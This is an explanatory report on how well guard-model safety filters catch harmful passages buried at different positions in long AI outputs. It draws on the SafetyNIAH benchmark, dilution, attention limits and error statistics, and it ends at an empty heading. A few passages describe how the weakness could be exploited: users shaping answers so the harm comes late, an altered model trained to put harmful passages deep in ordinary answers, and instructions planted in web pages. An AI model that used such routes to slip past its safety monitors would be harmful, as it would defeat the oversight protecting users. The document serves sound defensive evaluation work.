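# How well safety filters detect harmful passages at different positions in long AI outputs

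## What an output filter does and why position matters

An output filter is a program that examines the text a language model has generated and can block it, cut it off or flag it for review. Companies that run chatbots put these filters between the model and the user because the model's own safety training sometimes fails. Many output filters are also language models. Developers make these guard models by training an existing model to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

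Developers have trained and tested guard models almost entirely on short texts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) drew its test passages from seven public collections of labelled responses, whose average response lengths range from 60 to 272 words. Models in use today write much longer outputs, including reports, code and, for some models, thousands of words of intermediate reasoning before they answer. A harmful passage may make up 1% of such an output and can appear anywhere in it. The guards tested in *LongGuard* missed harmful passages far more often in long texts than in short ones, and at a given length their detection rate also varied with the passage's position.

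### Tokens, context windows and attention

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. A long answer takes thousands of these steps, and it can become harmful late in the text even if it began harmlessly.

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. A text can fit inside a guard's window and still be longer than any text the guard was trained on. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential guard trained with a sequence length of 4,096 tokens. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes one trained with a sequence length of up to 2,048 tokens.

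A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens while it processes the current one. Each attention head, one of many small units that work in parallel, distributes weights that add up to one across the tokens available to it. A guard that writes its verdict produces it from the last token of the input, which Chen and colleagues call the decision token. The more of its attention that token gives to harmless text, the less is left for the harmful passage. Some recent guards rely less on attention. In HaloGuard 2.0, only six of the 24 layers use full attention, while the other 18 carry forward a running state of fixed size.

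### From text to verdict

In an example from Lenin and colleagues, a user asks how toxic a pesticide is. Several paragraphs in, the answer begins giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

Output filters differ in what text they receive. Llama Guard takes four inputs: a written list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's, the conversation itself, and a description of the verdict's format. Guards usually judge a response together with its prompt, because a sentence like "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmless or harmful depending on what the user asked for. Other filters see only the response. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) scored only the generated text, using OpenAI's moderation service. In the pesticide case, the prompt is innocent, so seeing it would not help a filter detect the harm.

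The filter then turns the text into a score or a label. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the violated categories on a new line. The probability of the first word serves as the score. Chen and colleagues use the logits, the raw numbers from which a model computes its probabilities, and subtract the logit for "safe" from the logit for "unsafe". If the difference is positive, the guard outputs "unsafe".

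Filters can also produce a score in other ways. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 kinds of harm, and Saglam and Kalogerias use the highest. *AERIC* (2026), a work on monitoring dialogue for harm, similarly runs the guard model ShieldGemma under four separate policies and keeps the highest score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard that takes a developer's own written policy along with the content and reasons in writing before giving a conclusion. HaloGuard 2.0 produces a probability for every token of the response, so it needs a rule to combine them.

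A guard that writes its verdict can also produce an unreadable one. Chen and colleagues count this as a wrong answer. At 32,000 words, four of their guards failed this way on 6.5% to 39.7% of inputs. An operator has to decide in advance whether to let text through when the verdict is unreadable.

To turn a score into a decision, the operator sets a threshold, and the filter flags every text whose score reaches it. One way to choose the threshold is to try many on a set of labelled examples and keep the best. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this. Another is to start from how many refusals ordinary users will tolerate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests filters built on Anthropic's Claude models, compares them at thresholds where each refuses 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a collection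 of real conversations. Either way, the threshold fits the texts used to choose it. The harmful turn in the pesticide answer may well raise the score but leave it below a threshold chosen for 200-word answers.

The application determines what happens after a flag. It can cut the answer off, replace the rest with safe text, or let the answer finish and send it to a reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company's platform returns a normal response to the developer with a refusal marker and the name of the policy area. The developer can then send the same request to another Claude model. For biology, a flag on Claude Fable 5 automatically sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in that field, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

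Some systems flag harmful conversations without blocking any output. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses a conversation right after responding, and the assessment goes to offline review. On Fable 5, the system caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, with a reported false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both miss.

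Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference* that if a filter waits for the complete answer, the user either reads the harmful text before the operator withdraws it or waits for the check to finish. A filter that checks the answer during generation can step in sooner, though the user may already have seen some of the text. The billing rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* accordingly distinguish blocks that come before any output from blocks in midstream. The first several paragraphs of the pesticide answer contain nothing to block, so an output filter that doesn't hold text back can at best stop the answer in midstream.

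### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical example, an operator runs a filter over 1,000 answers. Reviewers have already established that 100 are harmful and 900 are harmless.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All answers | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Unsafe recall is the share of harmful answers that the filter flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The filter misses the other 20, so its false-negative rate is 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that the filter flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is of little use because a filter that never flags anything would score 90%,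 compared with 93.5% for this one.

If the operator lowers the threshold so that the filter flags 90 of the harmful answers and 135 of the harmless ones, recall rises to 90%. But the false-positive rate triples to 15%, precision drops to 40%, and F1 drops to 0.55.

Precision and F1 also depend on how common harm is, so their benchmark values can be misleading for a product. Mishra and colleagues had seven open models answer about 6,000 prompts, around half of them labelled malicious, but only 3.66% of the resulting prompt-response pairs were harmful. At that rate, the filter in the table (recall 80%, false-positive rate 5%) would have a precision of about 38%. HaloGuard 2.0 has a precision of 84.1%, a recall of 80.5% and a false-positive rate of 14.3% on six English benchmarks, where nearly half of the responses are harmful. If only 3.66% of responses were harmful, the same recall and false-positive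 rate would give a precision of roughly 18%.

Unsafe recall, the share of harmful texts that a filter flags, is the main measure of how position affects detection. If a tester moves a harmful passage from the start of a text to the end, the text should still be flagged, so any change in recall comes from the move. Recall should be reported with the false-positive rate at the same text length, because a filter that flags every long text has perfect recall on long texts. An overall F1 score can completely hide a filter's failure to detect late harm. When very few of a benchmark's harmful texts have the harmful passage near the end, a filter can miss all of them and its F1 will barely drop.

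### How harm ends up deep in an output

The pesticide answer is an accident because neither the user nor the operator wanted it. In FineHarm, the data set that Li and colleagues built, 160 of 12,837 harmful responses came from prompts with no harmful intent. That is about 1%, but it is weak evidence of how often such accidents happen in use, since the team gathered harmful responses on purpose. Long outputs create more opportunities for accidents. A reasoning model may work through dangerous detail before it declines a request, and a long report may reproduce something harmful from a source document. Lenin and colleagues add that web pages and documents in a model's context can contain instructions planted by the people who wrote them, so harm that looks accidental to the user may be deliberate. In a true accident, nobody chooses where the harmful passage appears. The operator, who controls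 the filter, the threshold and the maximum length of an answer, can then reasonably judge the filter by its average performance over the positions where harm tends to occur.

When a user shapes the request, the filter should be judged by its recall at the weakest position rather than by that average. The user can't change the weights of the model or the filter, and the model may still refuse. But the user controls the prompt, which partly determines the length, format and order of the answer, and can try many times to see which answers get through. An earlier HaloGuard model missed harmful material that came after a long stretch of harmless text, so its developers changed how they run the guard on long responses.

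Someone with access to a model's weights or training data can also remove its tendency to refuse. In principle, they could train it to put harmful passages late in otherwise ordinary answers, even for users who didn't ask for anything harmful. A person who runs the altered model on their own computer can leave the filter out, so the relevant case here is an altered model run by an operator who still controls the filter.

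There is little evidence on where harm appears in the outputs of models with weakened safety training. Li and colleagues and Lenin and colleagues both used such models to generate harmful examples. These models tend to produce harmful content immediately. In the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0, which mixes their responses with those of ordinary models, 141,599 of 144,721 harmful responses are harmful from the first token, and the other 2.2% have some safe text first. Li and colleagues, however, found harmful words spread roughly evenly over the responses in FineHarm. The two findings are compatible, because a response can be harmful from beginning to end. A guard's training data may therefore have evenly spread harmful words but contain few responses in which the harm begins late.

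### Filters on prompts and filters on outputs

A prompt filter checks what the user asks, and an output filter checks what the model writes. Inan and colleagues made these separate tasks for a single guard model, which they believed no one had done before. Across the 41,944 pairs that Mishra and colleagues collected, the label on the prompt matched the label on the exchange in 50.46% of cases, barely better than chance, and at least 93% of the answers to malicious-labelled prompts were safe. Some of this mismatch arises because two of their four sources define "malicious" as an attempt to override the model's instructions rather than a request for harmful content. Still, the response clearly carries information that the prompt lacks. After the team trained Llama Guard 3 on their pairs, its precision was 75% when given the response and 7% when the response was withheld, at about the same recall.

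Position also affects detection differently in prompts and responses. Chen and colleagues found that guards caught harmful prompts best when the harmful passage was at the beginning or end of the text. In responses, guards did best when the passage was at the beginning, and about as badly when it was at the end as in the middle. Anyone who applied the prompt result to outputs would therefore overestimate how well guards detect late harm, which is the case that worries operators.

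A filter can also receive the response but still base its verdict on the prompt. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 matched pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. After its first round of training, their guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe response, which a guard that read the responses and made errors would sometimes have done. On the harmful responses, its median first flag came 40 tokens before the harm began. Such a guard would look excellent in a careless test of position, because with a harmful prompt in the input, its verdict and therefore its recall would be the same wherever the harmful passage appeared.

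## How placement tests are built

A placement test puts a short passage with a known label into a longer harmless text and checks whether the filter still gives the right verdict. The passage is called the needle, and the text around it is called the filler. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published SafetyNIAH (Safety Needle-in-a-Haystack), a placement benchmark for guard models.

### Needles and filler

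The needles in SafetyNIAH come from 17 public safety benchmarks, of which 15 supply prompts and seven supply responses. Each needle keeps its original safe or unsafe label. Chen and colleagues sampled needles separately for each of eight text lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words, producing a pool of about 15,200 entries. When the needle is a response, the guard also receives the short question it answers, and only the response gets longer.

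The totals are consistent with a quota of 50 unsafe and 50 safe responses from each of the seven sources at each length. Small sources, such as XSTest, a benchmark of excessive caution in language models, have to reuse responses to fill it. XSTest has only 78 unsafe responses for 400 places, so some must appear at several lengths. It also counts as much toward average recall as SafeRLHF, which has more than 8,000 unsafe responses. The mix of harm in the test may be quite different from that in a real product.

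For the filler, the team sampled 500,000 articles from English Wikipedia and joined consecutive sentences into chunks of at most 2,048 characters, or roughly 340 words. A set of guard models then classified every chunk twice, once as a prompt and once as a response. The team dropped a chunk if any model flagged it in either role. Without this step, a text with a safe needle might contain a harmful passage from an article about poisons and be wrongly labeled safe.

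The screening guards were among the 15 guards that the team later tested. Because the screening guards had already classified every chunk of filler as safe, their false-positive rates on SafetyNIAH are probably lower than they would be on ordinary long texts.

Every needle appears with two sorts of filler. Random filler consists of chunks chosen at random, so a passage about pesticides may sit between a footballer's biography and a list of railway stations. Related filler consists of the chunks closest to the needle according to an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the subjects are similar. With two versions of each of the 15,200 entries, the benchmark has 30,400 texts. Of these, 17,600 are unsafe and 12,800 are safe; 19,200 are prompts and 11,200 are responses.

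Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 800 of the needles, replacing the original filler with real chatbot conversations, computer code or Chinese Wikipedia. Recall fell as texts got longer with all three fillers. Each filler had only 50 unsafe texts at each length, or about ten per position, which is too few to show whether position has the same effect as it did with the original filler.

### The placement formula

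SafetyNIAH uses five positions: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. For a text of L words, a needle of n words and a position p, the formula gives the amount of filler on each side:

words before = (L − n) × p, rounded down

words after = L − n − words before

Take a 100-word needle at 25% in a text of 4,096 words. That leaves 3,996 words of filler, and a quarter of them, 999 words, go before the needle. The other 2,997 go after it. The needle share, which is the needle's length divided by the length of the whole text, is 100 / 4,096, or 2.4%. The same needle at the same position looks very different at other lengths:

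| Text length (words) | Words before | Words after | Needle share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 39 | 117 | 39% |
| 4,096 | 999 | 2,997 | 2.4% |
| 32,768 | 8,167 | 24,501 | 0.3% |

Position is the share of the filler that comes before the needle. A 200-word needle in a 256-word text leaves only 56 words of filler, so each step from one position to the next shifts the needle by just 14 words. Results at the shortest length therefore provide almost no evidence about the effect of position.

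Each entry in the pool also has just one length and one position, so the needles at the start of 4,096-word texts are different passages from those at the end. Chance differences between the two groups can look like an effect of position, especially when each group has few needles.

### Separating length from dilution

The main benchmark lengthens texts by adding harmless filler, so the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of them. A drop in recall could come from either change. The filter might handle long inputs badly whatever they contain, or the higher proportion of harmless text might make the harmful passage harder to detect, which is called dilution.

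To separate dilution from other effects of length, Chen and colleagues built a control set, Needle-Repeat, in which copies of the unsafe needle fill the entire text. The set has 8,800 texts, one for each unsafe entry in the pool. A 100-word needle needs about 41 copies to reach 4,096 words. Because the needle share is 100% at every length, any drop in recall must come from something other than dilution that changes with length. Recall still fell, but only about a third as far as it did with harmless filler.

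The Needle-Repeat control has weaknesses. More copies mean more harmful content, which could offset some of the drop in detection caused by length. Forty-one copies of one passage are also an unusual input for any guard. And because Needle-Repeat has no safe needles, it can't show whether a guard flags repetition itself. A matching set of repeated safe passages would test this.

### Asking a model to name the harmful sentences

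In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested three general-purpose language models (LLaMA-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral) rather than guard models, and put the harmful content in prompts rather than outputs. Each prompt is a numbered list of unconnected sentences, mostly from social media, and the model has to return the numbers of the hateful, offensive or toxic ones.

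Ghorbanpour and Fraser build prompts in which harmful sentences make up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the text. Most prompts are between 600 and 6,000 tokens long. Their abstract gives 1% as the lowest share, but their list of settings starts at 5%. They place the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of the prompt, or spread them throughout. They run each setting 128 times, drawing new random sentences each time, then pool the answers.

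The position test uses prompts of 1,500 tokens in which 25% of the sentences are harmful. Sentences average about 30 tokens, so a prompt has around 50 of them, 12 or 13 of which are harmful. When all the harmful sentences are in the first third, they make up about three quarters of that third. Such a dense cluster is much easier to notice than a 100-word harmful passage in 4,096 words, so a model that does well on this test may still miss a single harmful passage deep in a report.

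A guard that calls a SafetyNIAH text unsafe gets full credit even if it is reacting to the filler or the user's question. The numbered list avoids this problem because a model gets credit only for pointing to the right sentences. But an output filter needs to find only one harmful sentence to stop an answer. A model that finds one of 12 has a recall of 8% by Ghorbanpour and Fraser's measure, although a filter built on it would have blocked the text.

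Their design can also test length separately from dilution without repeating harmful sentences. The prompt can grow from 600 to 6,000 tokens while the harmful share stays at 25%. The model must also produce a longer list of numbers, which may be harder in itself. In a separate test of dilution, they keep the number of harmful sentences fixed and add harmless ones. For example, ten harmful sentences make up 50% of a 20-sentence list but 5% of a 200-sentence list.

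They also gave each model the sentences one at a time, which shows what it can recognise without surrounding text. Even SafetyNIAH's shortest texts contain filler, so its baseline recall may already be reduced.

### Scoring unreadable replies

Chen and colleagues count every unreadable reply as wrong. They score it as "safe" if the text is harmful and "unsafe" if the text is harmless, which lowers recall on both kinds of text.

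The benchmark counts an unreadable reply as an error whether the text is harmful or harmless. No operator would get both kinds of error from unreadable replies. An operator who lets these texts through will miss the harmful ones, while one who blocks them will block the harmless ones too.

The rule makes a big difference for WildGuard, a guard model with seven billion parameters. At 32,768 words, its unsafe recall is 0.09%, or two of 2,200 harmful texts (prompts and responses together). It also gave unreadable replies to about 1,509 of all 3,800 texts (39.7%). It got 689 harmless texts wrong, so at most 689 of the unreadable replies belong to harmless texts and at least 820 belong to harmful ones. An operator who blocked every text with an unreadable reply would stop between 37% and 69% of the harmful texts. The same policy would block 43% of the harmless ones, so WildGuard is still useless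 at this length, but it fails in a different way than a recall of 0.09% suggests.

A parsing failure can hide good detection. Another guard, YuFeng-XGuard, had a recall of 10.6% on 320 long harmful prompts that imitate a series of earlier conversations, but 88.1% of its replies could not be parsed. It flagged 34 of the 38 prompts for which its reply could be parsed.

If unreadable replies are left out of the count, recall covers only the texts that the guard could process, and long texts will look easier than they are if failures become more common as texts grow. It is better to report the unreadable share separately at each length and position and then apply the operator's actual rule. Chen and colleagues limited their guard-by-guard comparison of positions to texts of 8,192 and 16,384 words, partly to keep unreadable replies from distorting it.

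A failure can be harder to spot in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's test because they instruct the model to output nothing if it is unsure. An empty reply therefore counts as a valid answer that no sentence is harmful. A model that breaks down and returns nothing would look the same as one that read the list and missed every harmful sentence.

### How much one cell can show

The most important figure for output filters is recall on harmful responses at a single length and position. SafetyNIAH has 5,600 unsafe response texts spread over eight lengths and five positions. Each combination of length and position has 140 texts, made from 70 needles with two versions each.

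If a guard catches half of the 140 texts, the usual 95% confidence interval is 50% plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 140), or about 8 percentage points. This formula treats the texts as independent, but a guard that misses a needle in random filler will often miss it in related filler too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to adjust for such clusters. The cell's effective size is 140 divided by one plus the correlation between the verdicts on the two versions, so if the verdicts always match, it is 70, or one observation per pair.

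| Correlation between the two versions | Effective size | Margin for one cell | Margin for the gap between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | ±8 points | ±12 points |
| 0.5 | 93 | ±10 points | ±14 points |
| 1 | 70 | ±12 points | ±17 points |

If a single guard flags 55% of responses with the needle at the start and 45% with the needle at the end, the gap could easily be chance. Averaging over 15 guards only partly reduces this uncertainty, because all 15 are tested on the same 70 needles. If the needles at one position happen to be harder to detect, they will be harder for most of the guards.

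Chen and colleagues computed 95% intervals for their overall scores by resampling individual texts. This treats the two versions of a needle as unrelated, which makes the intervals somewhat too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem, for questions with several paraphrases, by resampling whole questions. The equivalent here would be to resample whole needles. The paper also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

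A larger test can narrow the intervals. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates how many test items a comparison needs. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a test needs about 390 needles at each position to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap around 50% recall, and SafetyNIAH has 70. The library also corrects for the number of comparisons. This matters when testing 15 guards at eight lengths and five positions, because a few of the 600 recall figures are bound to stand out by chance.

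A cheaper way is to put the same needle at every position. The tester then looks at the difference for each needle, and it no longer matters that some needles are harder than others. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error for paired scores of this kind. With dᵢ as the difference for needle i, d̄ as the average difference and n as the number of needles, it is:

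SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Suppose a guard judges the same 70 needles at the start and at the end of a text. It catches 28 at both positions, 12 only at the start and two only at the end, and it misses the other 28 at both. Recall is 57% at the start and 43% at the end, a gap of 14 points. The paired formula gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so the gap is probably real. If the same two recalls had come from two separate groups of 70 needles, the margin would be about 16 points, and the tester could not conclude that the gap was real.

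### Whether the texts resemble real outputs

A test text made of 1,000 words of Wikipedia, a harmful passage and 3,000 more words of Wikipedia does not resemble a real chatbot answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on synthetic texts and call for tests on naturally occurring ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser acknowledge a similar limitation in their lists and add that the lack of a connected narrative may make the task easier.

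It is hard to say which way this biases the results. A harmful passage may stand out more among unrelated articles than in an answer that leads up to it gradually. But in a real answer about pesticides, the earlier paragraphs might help a guard detect the harmful part. Related filler partly imitates this, and guards caught slightly more needles with it than with random filler. The response needles are also complete short answers, so many presumably open with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". A harmful passage that begins on the tenth page of a real report would often lack that cue.

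Two other test sets in the same work use longer responses as needles, including models' written reasoning. The responses average 681 and 810 words in their sources. These needles are closer to what current models write, but the team padded them with Wikipedia chunks too.

The correct label for a needle can also depend on the text around it. A racist slogan is plainly hateful on its own, but in the middle of an article on the history of segregation it may be a legitimate quotation. Related filler might change the label in this way, though random filler usually won't. Whether a document's length should affect its label is a policy question. Working instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous in a 32,768-word document as on a single page, but a reviewer might reasonably pass a long document that contains one rude remark. SafetyNIAH counts it as an error when a guard does so. People would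 need to relabel a sample of the finished texts to find out how much this matters.

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested guards on responses that a real system could have produced, with nothing pasted into them. They studied systems that look up documents and add them to the user's question before the model answers. Eight models answered thousands of harmful questions, each with five Wikipedia documents attached, which produced 54,179 responses. Five guards judged every response twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and its documents.

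Their main measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the guard's verdict changes. On average, 8.4% of the verdicts on responses flipped. One document was enough to cause most of the flips, which is another reason to test needles with no filler. Calculating the flip rate doesn't require labels, so an operator could use it on unreviewed real traffic. But a flip may correct a mistake. When She and colleagues checked 150 flips by hand, 64% went from a right verdict to a wrong one, and the rest went from wrong to right.

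This design adds text to the question, so it doesn't show what happens when the harmful part of an answer moves. The matched pairs that Lenin and colleagues built for HaloGuard 2.0 come closer, because one response in each pair is a connected answer that becomes harmful partway through. But a tester can't move the point where it becomes harmful without rewriting the answer, and the rewritten version would differ in more than position.

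## Why a harmful passage is missed as the text around it grows

On SafetyNIAH, guards flag an average of 73.1% of unsafe texts at 256 words but only 23.0% at 32,768 words, a drop of 50.12 percentage points. More than half of the drop occurs by 4,096 words, where the average is 43.8%. These averages combine prompts and responses, and individual guards differ widely.

| Guard | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 |
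|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| Average of all 15 | 73.1% | 60.8% | 43.8% | 31.2% | 23.0% | 86.7% | 88.0% |

WildGuard starts with better recall than Llama Guard 3 but falls to almost none as the text grows, partly because of its unreadable replies. The most robust guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, loses only 15 points of recall, though it also flags about a fifth of harmless texts at every length. Its written reasoning can't fully explain its robustness, because GuardReasoner and Nemotron Reasoning also write out their reasoning and lose 44 and 63 points.

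The 15 guards are 13 models, because two versions of Qwen3Guard each appear twice, in a strict and a loose mode. These two versions have a third label, "controversial". One of them catches 87.9% of unsafe texts at 256 words in strict mode and 56.5% in loose mode.

Chen and colleagues describe the fall in recall as monotonic, which is true of the average but not of every guard. NemotronGuard V2's recall drops to 17.1% at 4,096 words and then rises to 25.1% at 32,768. NemotronGuard V3 and Llama Guard 4 also recover slightly at the longest length, but for Llama Guard 4 the gain is only seven texts out of 2,200.

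Safe recall, the share of harmless texts that a guard labels safe, barely changes on average as texts get longer. (Chen and colleagues' text reports a fall of 1.30 points, but the figures in their table average out to a rise of 1.30.) It fell for the four guards that often gave unreadable replies at 32,768 words, since those replies count as errors. In the other 11 rows of the results it rose, by 7.9 points on average, because these guards became more likely to label any text safe. The most extreme case is ShieldGemma, which labels every text safe at 16,384 and 32,768 words, so it has perfect safe recall but catches no harmful texts.

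The size of the loss depends on the filler. When the team put the needles into other kinds of text, the average recall of six guards fell as the text grew from 256 words. It dropped from 68.7% to 27.3% in chatbot conversations, from 71.7% to 38.7% in Chinese Wikipedia, and from 83.7% to 49.0% in computer code. Because the needles were the same, they can't explain the 15-point gap between conversations and code at 256 words. Perhaps a harmful passage stands out more in code than in a conversation, which already contains similar requests and replies.

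### How much of the loss is dilution

Recall falls much less in the Needle-Repeat control, where copies of the needle fill the whole text, than it does with harmless filler. Averaged over the 13 models, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode, recall fell from 85.41% to 67.50% with repeated needles and from 76.04% to 25.10% with harmless filler. By simple subtraction, length would account for about 18 points of the loss with harmless filler and dilution for about 33, but this split is rough because the extra copies may hide part of the effect of length.

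Detection also fell as the needle made up a smaller share of the text. Among responses, guards caught 83.5% of harmful texts when the needle made up at least half of the text and 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%. For prompts, the figures were 73.7% and 31.7%. These figures alone can't separate the effect of dilution from that of length, because a 100-word needle falls below 0.5% only in a text of more than 20,000 words.

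Recall falls even when the entire text is harmful. Chen and colleagues suggest that some texts overflow the guard's context window and that others reach positions the guard never saw in training. Evidence from other tasks suggests that length can reduce performance even within the window. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge and inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge cases, but its accuracy dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when the inserted text was only blank space, and even when the team hid the inserted tokens from the model so that only the distance between facts and question increased. None of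 these tasks involved a filter, and deciding whether a passage is harmful probably takes less reasoning than solving a mathematics problem. Still, the results make it plausible that length itself causes some of the loss with repeated needles.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser also found dilution when they asked general-purpose models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to list the harmful sentences in a prompt. Both recall and precision fell as they added harmless sentences. When given one sentence at a time, LLaMA-3 found 89% of the hateful sentences, 89% of the offensive ones and 98% of the toxic ones, so it could recognise most of what it later missed. Context-window overflow can't explain the drop either, because it appeared in prompts of 6,000 tokens or less, and LLaMA-3 has a window of about 8,000.

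The models were fairly good at estimating how many sentences were harmful, but they often picked the wrong ones. When LLaMA-3 judged sentences one at a time, it labeled 71% of the sentences in the hate-speech collection hateful, although only 38% were. In a long list, the share it flagged was close to the true share. A filter would still block a text containing a harmful sentence, even if the model flagged the wrong sentence.

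Ghorbanpour and Fraser also held prompt length fixed and varied the share of harmful sentences. Recall and precision on harmful sentences kept rising up to 50%, the highest share tested, so an operator worried about missed harm can treat a higher share as easier. Their abstract gives 25% as the share at which models perform best, based on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences. Above that share, macro-F1 levelled off or fell because the models wrongly flagged more harmless sentences.

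She et al. offer some evidence against the idea that guards become steadily less reliable as text is added. When they attached documents to a user's question, the first document caused most of the changed verdicts. When gpt-oss-20b judged responses, the share of verdicts that changed rose from 12.4% with one document to 15.5% with eight. For the other guards, the increase was at most 1.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause of the instability.

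But the documents could be as short as 1,000 characters, so even ten of them may add up to only about 1,700 words, well short of the lengths at which most guards fail on SafetyNIAH. When a guard judges a response, the added documents also leave the response itself unchanged. And the flip rate includes changes in both directions, which can hide a growing tendency to miss harm. More documents did lead two guards to miss more harm. On harmful prompts, where the correct label is known, the share of Llama Guard 4's flips that went from right to wrong rose from 55.1% with one document to 94.7% with ten. For Llama Guard 3, it rose from 50.4% to 75.1%.

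She and her colleagues also tested harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Only a third of the flips on these prompts were errors, so the documents mostly corrected false alarms. The researchers suggest that ordinary informational text makes a guard more likely to return "safe" whatever the prompt contains. That fits the rise in safe recall on SafetyNIAH.

### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues looked inside six of the guards to find out how dilution leads to a miss. In their explanation, the decision token (the last token of the input) gives less attention to the needle as the filler grows. The guard's score for "unsafe" then falls relative to its score for "safe" until the verdict flips to "safe".

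An attention head first gives every available token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. For a token with score eᵢ, the weight is:

weight of token i = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

The sum in the denominator covers every token, so each additional token takes some weight from the others, even if its score is low. Suppose a needle has 100 tokens, each scoring 3 points higher than every filler token. Since exp(3) is about 20.1, one needle token gets about as much weight as 20 filler tokens. With 100 filler tokens, the needle's share of the attention is 100 × 20.1 / (100 × 20.1 + 100), or about 95%. With 30,000 filler tokens, it is about 6%.

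| Filler tokens | Needle's share of attention, advantage of 3 | Needle's share of attention, advantage of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 17% | 80% |
| 30,000 | 6% | 57% |

The attention head still gives each token of the harmful passage 20 times as much weight as a filler token, but the filler tokens far outnumber those in the passage. To keep 95% of its attention on the passage among 30,000 filler tokens, the head would need a score advantage of 8.7 per token, which is a factor of about 6,000.

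Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that whenever all scores stay between fixed limits, the weight on any one token must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens n grows. They also trained a small model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but spread out as the sets grew.

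How soon this becomes a problem depends on the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores. On a piece of code about 4,000 tokens long, Veličković and colleagues measured an average gap of 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model, with a range from 2.3 to 14.8. A head with the average gap could put at most about half of its attention on a 100-token harmful passage among 30,000 filler tokens, while the head with the largest gap could still put nearly all of it there. So this limit doesn't make a guard certain to fail at the lengths in use today, provided that some of its heads score harmful text far enough above filler.

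In the six guards, total attention to the needle, the harmful passage, fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words. The share of the text taken up by a needle of fixed length fell much more, by a factor of 128, so the guards still distinguish the needle from the filler to some extent. The lost attention went to the filler. Attention to the chat template and other fixed parts of the input fell slightly in most of the models. With repeated needles, attention to harmful text was higher at 32,768 words than at 256.

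An attention head passes on a weighted blend of information from all the tokens. If 95% of the weight is on a harmful passage, the blend mostly describes that passage, but at 6% it mostly describes the surrounding Wikipedia text. Later layers work from this blend, and the guard ends up with a smaller margin (the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe"). In all six guards, the average margin on unsafe texts was lower at 32,768 words than at 256, and in several of them it fell below zero for many texts, which makes the verdict "safe". Margins did not generally fall when the harmful passage was repeated.

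That last result seems at odds with the 18 points of recall lost to repetition. But the 18 points is a mean over 13 models, and the internal measurements cover only six of them, so the other seven may account for most of the loss. If the six had lost nothing, the other seven would have lost about 33 points on average. That is possible, but it would mean that the internal analysis covers the guards in which length matters least.

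### Testing the explanation

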